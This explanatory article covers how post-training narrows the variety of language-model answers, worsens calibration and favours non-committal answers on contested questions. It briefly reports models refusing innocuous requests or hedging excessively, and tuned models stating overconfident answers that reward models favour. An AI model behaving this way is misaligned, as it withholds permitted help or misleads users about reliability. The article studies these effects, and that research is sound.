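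DPO removed more variety from the model that had more left. It removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points, more than a third, but only 4 of Think's 38, about a tenth. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much each stage narrows answers on its own, because if two stages would remove much the same answers, the loss is attributed to whichever comes first. Instruct and Think both ended with about a third of the base model's variety, so a developer who widened the SFT data might find that DPO undid most of the benefit.

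The averages hide some increases in variety. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO increased the variety of Instruct's answers from 0.105 to 0.141. Reinforcement learning, which involved no human preferences at this step, then reduced it to 0.078, a drop equal to 37% of the base model's variety on the task.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data, especially Think's reliance on two teachers. That is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting point and in whether the model reasons before it answers. A cleaner test would train the base model directly on each set of SFT examples, or vary only the number of teachers.

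Most of the RL-Zero models improved little over the base model. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In paired comparisons of stories, an AI judge preferred them to the base model about half the time. Models that still behave much like the base model will keep most of its variety, so the RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety.

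One exception was a version trained for longer on code. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the average distance between its programs was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Its correct programs were fairly alike, however, with an average distance of 0.07. It is still an open question whether reinforcement learning can produce a polished assistant that keeps the base model's range.

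### Which kinds of answer narrowed most

The base model's variety differed widely between tasks, and so did the losses.

| Task | Embedding distance: base | Think | Instruct | Effective answers: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
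| User requests (WildBench) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The effective number of stories fell by nearly two thirds, but the AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Tuning improved the individual stories and made the set more uniform, as it did with the Llama stories that Shypula and colleagues tested.

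Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost about as much variety on news summaries (80%) as on two tasks involving values, PRISM (78%) and TruthfulQA (79%), which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. It lost 48% on WildBench, which they also classify as a values task. These figures don't support their claim that Think lost the most variety on tasks involving values.

A large loss of variety on PRISM also doesn't show that opinions disappeared. Sentence embeddings respond strongly to topic, so essays for and against rent control may have similar embeddings, and the base model can score highly on variety by going off topic. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

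Their NLI measure comes closer to the question. It is 0 when answers imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. These drops are small compared with the fall in embedding distance, and they suggest that Think in particular still makes conflicting statements from one sample to the next. But the method matches sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, which is crude for long texts. The contradictions could reflect different positions or plain inconsistency. To find out which, researchers would have to label the stance of each answer, as Lake and colleagues did on their much smaller set of samples.

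Variety in wording, by contrast, often increased. On the story task, a length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think. The count pools all the text, so some of this increase may come from the base model repeating phrases within a story. Still, someone who looked only at wording would conclude that tuning had made the stories more varied.

Karouzos and colleagues slightly understate the losses because they sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Compared with the recommended settings, this reduced the embedding distance between the base model's answers by about 11% on average, which is small next to the 62% that Think lost at SFT.

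### How much of the loss was mistakes

The filtering account predicts that much of the lost variety came from bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where a program can check the answers. For each model, they calculated the average distance between all 16 answers and the average distance between the correct ones. If tuning had removed only errors, the first average would fall and the second would stay the same.

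The kind of variety lost differed between two tasks, IFEval and HumanEval. In IFEval, the model must obey a checkable instruction, such as a length limit. The base model's answers had an average distance of 0.349, and its correct answers were nearly as varied, at 0.333. For Instruct, both figures were about 0.155, so it had lost valid ways of following the instructions. On HumanEval, the base model's programs had an average distance of 0.411, but its correct programs averaged only 0.123. Instruct's figures were 0.093 and 0.091, so most of the variety it lost was among programs that didn't work.

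Karouzos and colleagues estimate the genuine share of the narrowing, the part that remains among correct answers, at 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for the programming benchmark MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. These figures are uncertain, because dividing the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers, using their published averages for the two finished models, gives 91–95% for IFEval, 60–71% for mathematics and 62–65% for MBPP. The researchers may have averaged over models or problems in another way. IFEval ranks above mathematics and HumanEval ranks last in both calculations, but the genuine share for MBPP differs substantially between them.

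A comparison of the programs' structure supports the higher figure for MBPP. Karouzos and colleagues broke each correct program into its grammatical parts and scored pairs of programs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pairs that shared fewer parts. On MBPP this structural distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 for the base model to 0.53 for Think, and stayed at 0.59 for Instruct.

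The HumanEval figure is also weak because it compares the models on different sets of problems. A model's correct answers count only on problems it solved at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solved only 14% of HumanEval problems at all. Its score for correct programs therefore comes from at most 23 of the 164 problems, probably easy ones with an obvious solution, while the finished models' scores cover nearly all 164. The base model might have had many ways to solve the harder problems if it had been capable of solving them, but it wrote too few correct programs for anyone to measure this.

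The results partly support both sides. On HumanEval, variety dropped a lot, mostly because failures were removed, as Lake and colleagues would expect. On IFEval and in mathematics, more than half the drop was among correct answers, so filtering alone can't explain it. Dividing the drop this way doesn't show what caused the narrowing among correct answers. For Think, most of that narrowing happened during SFT, which the mathematics of the RLHF objective doesn't cover.

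The split is also of little use for essays or opinions, because it requires an answer key and contested questions don't have one. Someone would first have to decide which of the base model's arguments about rent control were reasonable and which were junk, and that judgement would largely determine the result.

### Turning off the reasoning

Think writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, which could lead every attempt to the same conclusion. The narrowing might therefore come from the reasoning step rather than from what the model has learned. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving Think an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer directly.

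One study reports that having the model answer without reasoning recovered no variety, and concludes that the narrowing is in the model's weights. But in its results by task, answers became more varied without reasoning on all three summarisation tasks, and greatly so on two.

| Task | Base model | Think with reasoning | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
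| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

On the Reddit posts, Think without reasoning regained more than four fifths of the lost distance. The summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred Think's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time when Think reasoned and 50% when it did not. For the Reddit posts, the rate fell from 38% to 13%. Some of the regained variety therefore probably came from bad summaries, and there is no answer key to separate these from good ones.

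The results on the other tasks support the conclusion that reasoning did not make Think's answers narrow. Average variety did not change when the reasoning section was left empty, although stories became a little more varied and HumanEval programs less varied. Accuracy fell sharply on the harder problems, by 32 percentage points on HumanEval, so the reasoning clearly helped Think solve them. The test is somewhat artificial, because the developers trained Think to reason before answering and an empty reasoning section is unfamiliar input.

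Karouzos and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". They tried only one change at inference, which is too little to support that claim. Asking for several answers at once, for instance, has increased variety in other tuned models, but they didn't test it. They also discarded the reasoning before measuring anything, so their results don't show whether Think used similar reasoning to reach its similar answers.

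### Is safety training to blame?

Models may sound alike because developers have trained them to be careful. Safety training can include examples of refusals and of neutral answers on sensitive subjects. If these examples use standard phrases, a model that imitates them will give nearly identical answers whenever it refuses. Janus at first explained the reply about bugs this way, as an inclusive answer meant for controversial questions that the model had given in the wrong place.

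But answers also narrow substantially when training has no such purpose. Kirk and colleagues used preferences from raters who were choosing the better summary of a Reddit post, and RLHF made the summaries much more alike. Think's answers to school mathematics problems lost 70% of their variety, and its news summaries lost slightly more than its answers on contested topics. Caution does not readily explain this pattern. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to imitate two teachers, or to produce whatever scores best.

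Narrowing therefore doesn't require safety data, but safety data could still add to it. To measure its contribution, researchers could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same examples, add safety examples for only one copy, and compare the variety of answers on both sensitive and ordinary prompts. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues did this, and the Olmo 3 lines differ in too many other ways to serve as a substitute. Any effect might be strongest on prompts like those the model is trained to refuse, with some spillover onto harmless questions that look similar.

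### When a model varies too much

The comparisons so far have been with the base model or the SFT model. Someone who wants to simulate a survey needs to compare the model's answers with people's answers instead, and by that standard a tuned model can be too narrow or too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure the error by taking the probability that two independent model answers to the same prompt match and dividing it by the same probability for the target population. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, a higher ratio means the model is too narrow, and a lower one means it is too varied.

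We can compare the two city models from earlier, using the 50/30/20 split as the target. Two answers drawn from the target match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. For the model that answers Lisbon 90% of the time and Nairobi 10%, the probability is 0.82. That is about 2.2 times as high, so the model has a bit less than half as many effective choices as the target.

Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT has no built-in tendency towards either error. Part of their argument is that random error makes models narrower, which is why small training sets often produce narrow ones. Suppose the target is a fair coin, and that with little data half of all training runs end at 60% heads and half at 40%. The runs are right on average, but within each run two tosses match with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.50 for a fair coin.

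A model's starting point can outweigh this. If its probability is initially spread over a thousand tokens and it sees too little data, it still assigns too little probability to the tokens that are most likely under the target distribution, so its answers match each other too rarely. Skobelev and colleagues saw this when they trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. The models were too varied with the smallest training sets and too narrow with most larger ones.

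They also tested four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers. Before any further training, three of the models had between about a third and two thirds of the variety of real respondents (median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9). The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, a ratio of 1. A little fine-tuning on survey answers reduced its variety, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey.

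For code, the models were compared with human solutions that a programming site had accepted. Both Gemma models started out less varied than the human solutions and both Qwen models more varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four models closer to 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may again come from mistakes, because the human programs had all passed, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

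Matching the amount of human variety is also easier than matching human views. Suppose 60% of a group favour a policy, 30% oppose it and 10% are undecided. A model that favours the policy in 10% of its answers, opposes it in 30% and is undecided in 60% has exactly as much variety as the group, a ratio of 1, but it isn't distributionally pluralistic because it gives each view the wrong share overall.

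Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model that closely matches the target distribution must also have about the same variety. The model's chance of coincidence can differ from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1. SFT trains the model to reduce this divergence, which is why more human examples help. Preference tuning has a different optimum, and Skobelev and colleagues point out that more comparisons would bring a model closer to that optimum but wouldn't remove any narrowness in the optimum itself.

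## Whether tuned answers are hedged or overconfident

People who call tuned models hedged may mean that the models decline to take sides on contested questions, or that they express doubt about facts. The evidence on these two habits points in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong in its predictions", and that after RLHF the company's models could become too cautious, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging".

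### A contested question and a factual one

The table shows three made-up answers to each of two questions. The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, and Dar es Salaam is its largest city.

| Kind of answer | Should the US lower its drinking age to 18? | What is the capital of Tanzania? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Supporters say that people who can vote and enlist should be able to buy a beer. Opponents say the current limit protects young people. | Some people say Dodoma, while others say Dar es Salaam. |
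| Doubtful | Probably not, though I'm unsure how much more teenagers would drink. | I think it's Dodoma, but I'm not certain. |
| Overconfident | Yes, and it would certainly do no harm. | It's definitely Dar es Salaam. |

The both-sides answer is reasonable for the drinking age but silly for the capital, where it treats a common mistake as a point of view. The both-sides answer also expresses no doubt, and the one about the drinking age could make several false claims about alcohol in the same tone. The doubtful answer about the drinking age takes a side.

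One wrong answer, like the overconfident one about Tanzania, doesn't show that a model is overconfident. Answers given with 90% confidence should still be wrong one time in ten. Researchers therefore test calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy over many questions. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

"Confidence" can mean the probability that the model assigns to an answer, the share of repeated samples that agree, or the certainty stated in the answer, as a number or in words. Tuning can affect each differently.

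### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI used part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely for the pretrained model but much less well after post-training. OpenAI didn't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

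More recent models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. The paper sorts the answer options into ten bands by probability, then averages the gap between mean probability and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of options in each. This average, called the expected calibration error, is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The tuned figures below use the chat format that assistants normally run in.

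| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned | Calibration error: base | Calibration error: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. Average calibration error rose by 0.16, and the chat format accounted for only about 0.03 of this. But the comparison covers everything the developers did after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

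Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence in a way that ties calibration directly to narrowing. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model's most common answer should be right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

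Across more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while tuned models were often overconfident. In one family of models built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is fairly direct evidence that preference tuning worsens calibration, though it comes from a single family.

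Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. If a base model is right only 60% of the time when it puts 70% of its probability on one answer, shifting some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions of the training text. Pretraining therefore tends to correct the mismatch, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. SFT has the same kind of objective, but RLHF, DPO and RLVR don't. Slocum and colleagues likewise argue that the RLHF optimum puts very high probability on the preferred option regardless of the model's accuracy. If tuning raises a wrong answer's share from 30 to 48 of 50 samples, confidence rises from 60% to 96% with no gain in accuracy.

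By this measure, tuned models that reasoned before answering were overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems but underconfident on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on both sets. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many individual samples differed from it.

### How sure the model says it is

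Most users never see probabilities or draw 50 samples, so they rely on the confidence expressed in the text. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe putting 284 MMLU questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in 2023. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When prompts asked for such expressions or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% doubt. The certain answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, so expressed doubt carried some information about accuracy, but nearly half of the certain answers were wrong.

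A model that answers every question without expressing doubt sounds sure of all its answers, judging by an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. In a trivia game about capital cities, they showed 25 people the openings of a chatbot's answers and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on doubtful ones about 10% of the time. They also relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time.

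Asking the model for a percentage doesn't solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each of their models how likely each of four options was to be correct, taking the options in turn. The average calibration error was 0.61 for the tuned models and 0.39 for the base models. Tuning increased the error, but the base models were already poor at this task, despite their well-calibrated probabilities. A model that gave every option 86% would have an error of 0.61, since only a quarter of the options are correct.

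The models also stated higher confidence in answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation. The stated percentage averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, and the gap was 27 points when the models chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The researchers had supplied all the answers, right and wrong, so the models can't have been relying on the reasoning that produced them. A user can paste the model's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right, which should give a lower and usually better-calibrated figure.

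### Why preference data favours assertive answers

If people prefer answers that sound sure, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score those answers higher. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive raters found an answer and how highly other raters scored its overall quality. The correlation alone doesn't show a bias, because good answers may also warrant an assertive tone.

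In their experiment on errors, they used hidden instructions to make models write in an authoritative or a cautious tone, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and more when the tone was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers with the normal tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters who mistake tone for accuracy will reward assertiveness even if they care only about accuracy.

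Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the other models they tested at a given level of quality, but those models also differed from it in many other ways.

Zhou and colleagues found a slightly different bias in the preference datasets behind one open reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Raters therefore disliked doubt, and slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. The comparison doesn't control for quality, so some of the doubtful texts may have been rejected because they were worse.

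The RLHF objective can magnify these small differences. If raters chose a plain answer over a doubtful one 54% of the time and the reference model gave both equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would give the plain answer 83% of the time. The reward model seems to have a much stronger bias than the raters. Zhou and colleagues had it score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings means the plain one would be preferred more than 99% of the time. Openings without an answer are unusual input, so the exact scores are weak evidence.

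The same study compared models from successive stages of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base model and text-davinci-002, which was fine-tuned without RLHF, produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 produced more expressions of certainty.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar shift in numerical confidence. After answering common-sense questions, two SFT models gave varied confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 10, while versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top. To find the cause, the researchers added a high confidence score to one copy of each answer and a low score to another. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when human raters had rejected the answer.

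Ordinary preference data rarely includes numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this preference from human comparisons of them. They may have generalised from raters' dislike of doubtful wording. Whatever its source, the preference rewards a model for stating high confidence every time.

### Can training restore appropriate doubt?

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during PPO:

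adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5).

The reward model scores the answer with the confidence statement removed. A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 to the reward if that score is 1 above the running average and subtracts 0.8 if it is 1 below, in which case stating 10% would have earned a higher reward. Both methods improved calibration compared with ordinary PPO. The retrained reward model lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

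Neither method checks whether an answer is correct, which makes them easier to use but limits what a model can learn from them. Raters may prefer a charming false answer to a badly written true one. If they also overlook errors in assertive answers, the confidence of tuned answers will partly reflect how appealing those answers are to raters.

RLVR has correct answers to compare with, but it ordinarily doesn't use them to train stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent methods that add a reward for calibration. They use proper scoring rules, which give a model the best expected score when it states its honest probability. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it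 is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, but 0.30 if it states 100%.

Some evidence suggests that models already contain the information such training needs. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy can be read from a model's internal activity, but that the model's stated confidence follows a nearly unrelated pattern. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training led a model to state low confidence in most of its wrong answers, without reducing its accuracy. Overconfidence therefore seems to result from how developers have trained models and to be correctable, though these results don't show how widely developers now correct it.

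Preference tuning isn't the whole explanation either. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence to a small set of internal components, and adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. But the study covered only tuned models. Finding out when these components develop would require comparing checkpoints, which the study leaves for later work.

### What developers ask for on contested questions

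The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec treated taking sides and expressing doubt as separate matters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists the first version's defaults, which include "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as separate items.

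The second version made it clearer that silence isn't neutral, stating that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", as Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the section on objectivity, which calls for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

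These instructions would favour the both-sides answer about the drinking age, but they don't require one for every sensitive question. One of OpenAI's examples of a good answer gives a clear yes to "Do Black lives matter?" TechRadar objects to how the model then handles the follow-up "Don't all lives matter?", which shows how hard it is to decide which questions are open. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists objectivity as a user-level default, which users can override, next to a rule about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. So someone who wants only the case for a lower drinking age can ask for it.

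OpenAI has also published a test of political bias. According to the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the test penalises ChatGPT for speaking as though it had political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language, or covering only one side of a contested topic. The both-sides answer about the drinking age would avoid all three penalties. The doubtful answer would probably be penalised for giving a personal opinion, however well it matched the evidence. The article criticises OpenAI for never defining bias. This matters because the test can reward an answer for sounding neutral without establishing that its content is fair.

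Mirrored requests test whether a model argues opposing sides equally well. A researcher might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a lower drinking age and another against it, then compare their quality. Two one-sided essays can pass if they are equally well argued, but a model fails if it argues well for one side and adds a string of warnings to the other. Anthropic's published test of even-handedness uses pairs of this kind. A good score is only weak evidence of whether the model gives both-sides answers when nobody asks for a particular view.

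### Training a model to write neutrally

In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) aimed to produce answers that present both sides well. They adapted their standard from Wikipedia's neutral-point-of-view policy, under which articles should describe disputes without taking part in them. Four writers created 300 examples on controversial topics, and three to five annotators scored each one from 0 to 5. Examples with an average score of at least 3 counted as neutral.

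Four of their examples concern the drinking age. An answer that calls the current limit senseless scores 0. One that describes only the movement to lower it scores 2, even though it never openly endorses the change. A short summary of both positions scores 4, and a fuller one with reasons for each scores 4.33. The scale therefore rewards covering both sides and supporting them with detail, but not expressing doubt. The highest-scoring of the four answers expresses hardly any doubt about whether its arguments are sound.

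The researchers trained a reward model on the 300 examples, then used reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of parameters added to a model with about 20 billion parameters. They tested it with 1,190 prompts, some of which pushed for one side or asked for a personal opinion. An automatic rater judged 99% of the answers neutral, compared with 97% for the best alternative method. The share with supporting details rose from 60% to 85%, and the share that avoided oversimplifying rose from 69% to 91%. The automatic rater had agreed with the human label on 95% of the original examples, so the two-point gain in neutrality is less convincing than the gains in detail. The training also worked on 30 topics outside the original examples.

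This shows that reinforcement learning can produce both-sides answers very reliably when it rewards them. The RLHF objective doesn't favour such answers on its own, as the earlier example of compromise showed. Hoffmann and colleagues leave open how to choose the perspectives and how to define neutrality.

### Are both-sides answers a good default?

One argument for hedged answers is that many people use the same model. A columnist who favours a lower drinking age is only one of many people commenting on the issue, but an assistant that takes that position may give the same opinion to almost everyone who asks, because its samples resemble one another. A tendency that would be harmless in one person could then shift public opinion, and people who disagree would have good reason to distrust the assistant on other subjects.

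Many disagreements also have no answer that a developer could mark as correct. People can agree on how many accidents a lower drinking age would cause and still disagree about how much liberty is worth. Hoffmann and colleagues hope that fair descriptions of opposing views will reduce polarisation by helping people understand each other, but they tested only the answers, not their effect on readers.

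The most familiar objection is false balance. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately allow a widespread moral position equal standing with peer-reviewed studies. That is reasonable when the question is what people believe, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. Their highest-scoring answer on the drinking age presents the claim that the current limit reduces alcohol and drug use as the main argument for keeping it. The reader learns that one side makes this claim, but not how strong the evidence is. Attributing a factual claim to one side can therefore hide whether the claim is doubtful or settled.

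Both-sides answers can also be poor advice. A legislator about to vote on the drinking age already knows that people disagree, and needs help deciding which evidence to trust and which considerations matter most. The model could give a conditional judgement, such as "if preventing road deaths is your priority, the limit should stay at 21", and state its confidence in the effect on road deaths. This would give the legislator a conclusion while leaving the choice of values to them.

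Finally, a neutral format can hide a default view. Someone has to decide which positions to include, which comes first, and whether a compromise counts as a third position. Hoffmann and colleagues chose topics that are controversial from a US perspective, and a question that is open there may be settled elsewhere. A position missing from a balanced-looking summary is also harder to notice than a stated opinion, which readers can argue with. This is a reason not to present the format as neutral in itself, but it doesn't show that an openly opinionated assistant would be better, since its developer would still have chosen the opinion.

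These arguments favour both-sides answers mainly for disputes about values, with direct answers to any factual questions inside them.

### Where "hedged" fits

Tuned models' answers to contested political and moral questions can fairly be called "hedged" if the word means declining to take a side. Lake and colleagues measured a shift toward such answers in Llama 2 Chat, and OpenAI's instructions and tests encourage them. "Non-committal" would be more precise, because these answers needn't express any doubt. "Hedged" is mostly wrong for questions with a known answer, where tuned models tend to express too much confidence or leave out doubts that would have helped the reader.

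Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones are an exception. The excessive hedging that OpenAI described in 2023 for these requests is caution about the request, and may be unrelated to how much the model knows. Asking for a more uncertain tone can produce the same behaviour. When Hosking and colleagues told models to answer cautiously, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%, which doesn't help someone who wants an answer with an honest estimate of its reliability.

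Many practical questions mix facts and values. Whether a city should adopt rent control, for example, depends partly on how it would affect construction and partly on how much weight to give current tenants. The evidence suggests that a tuned model will often hedge on such questions by declining to choose between the values, while stating the facts overconfidently. However, none of these studies measured the confidence of individual claims within answers that present both sides.

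## What independent samples from a tuned model can and cannot recover

Drawing more independent samples from a tuned model gives a more precise estimate of that model's output distribution, but not of the distribution before tuning, because every sample comes from the tuned probabilities. Suppose a base model favours a policy in half its answers and tuning raises this to 98%. The standard error of the measured share is about 1.4 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.14 with 10,000. As the number of samples grows, the estimate converges on 98%, and the samples give no indication that the share was 50% before tuning.

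### How many draws a rare answer takes

Sampling can still turn up answers that tuning has made rare. An answer with probability p fails to appear in n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

draws, rounded up. An answer with a probability of 20% takes 14 draws. If tuning has cut it to 0.2%, it takes about 1,500, and 14 draws have less than a 3% chance of including it. Measuring how common an answer is takes many more. The last column below gives the number of draws at which the standard error is a tenth of the answer's true share.

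| Probability of the answer | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it | Draws to measure its share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 400 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 49,900 |

A user who draws 100 samples and never sees a particular view can conclude that the tuned model probably gives it less than 3% of the time. The user can't tell from those samples how often the base model gave that view, which might have been 1% of the time or 40%.

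Even an exact measurement of the tuned share wouldn't settle this, because different combinations of reference model and rater preferences can produce the same share. In the earlier 60/40 example, tuning at β = 0.1 took a reference model that split evenly between answers A and B to about 98% A. At the same β, a reference model that already gave A 90% would reach about the same share if only 55% of raters preferred A, so samples from the two tuned models would look alike.

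### When the original distribution could be calculated

In principle, someone who knows exactly what tuning did to the probabilities can undo it. The RLHF optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results. This multiplier is never zero, so the optimum deletes no answer that the reference model could give. Dividing by the multiplier reverses the step:

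ref(y) ∝ p*(y) · e^(−r(y)/β).

In the earlier city example, the optimum was 78% Lisbon, 17% Nairobi and 4% Osaka. Dividing the unrounded shares by their multipliers (about 7.4, 2.7 and 1) and rescaling recovers the original shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

Reweighting the samples to recover the reference model's distribution requires the reward of every answer. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in one answer's reward changes that answer's estimated weight by a factor of about 22,000. With DPO, the implied reward depends on the ratio between the tuned and reference probabilities, so calculating it requires the reference model, which could be sampled directly instead.

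In a simpler case, we can recover the original probabilities without knowing the rewards. Suppose tuning raised the probability of every whole answer to the same power, then rescaled the results to sum to 100%. Raters' preference for typical text would have this effect among equally good answers. If the power was 2, the three cities would go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 66%, 24% and 11%. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling would restore the original figures.

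We would still need to know the power to which tuning raised the original probabilities. If the original split was 60/40 and the power was 10, the tuned split is about 98/2. Assuming a power of 5 would give an estimate of 69/31 for the original split, and assuming 20 would give 55/45. Differences in reward can also easily make a rare answer more likely than a common one, and no single power can account for that, because raising probabilities to any positive power keeps them in the same order.

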